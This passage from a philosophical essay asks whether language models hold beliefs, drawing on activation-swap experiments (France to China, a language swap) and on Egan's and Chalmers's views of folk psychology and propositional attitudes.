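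The reply is weaker where one state serves many inferences. The swap from "France" to "China" changed several kinds of answer at once, as a change of belief should, though across all the categories such swaps failed more often than they succeeded at normal strength. Much then depends on what folk psychology is committed to. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan points out that arguments for eliminativism presuppose that folk psychology is a theory that posits beliefs. Some philosophers deny that everyday explanations imply anything about inner architecture, and Chalmers thinks that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them. On that view, a model could believe that a passage is Spanish through several states with different readers, as long as the readers' outputs are usually consistent. After the language swap they were inconsistent,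 and there may be no fact about which language the model believed it was reading.
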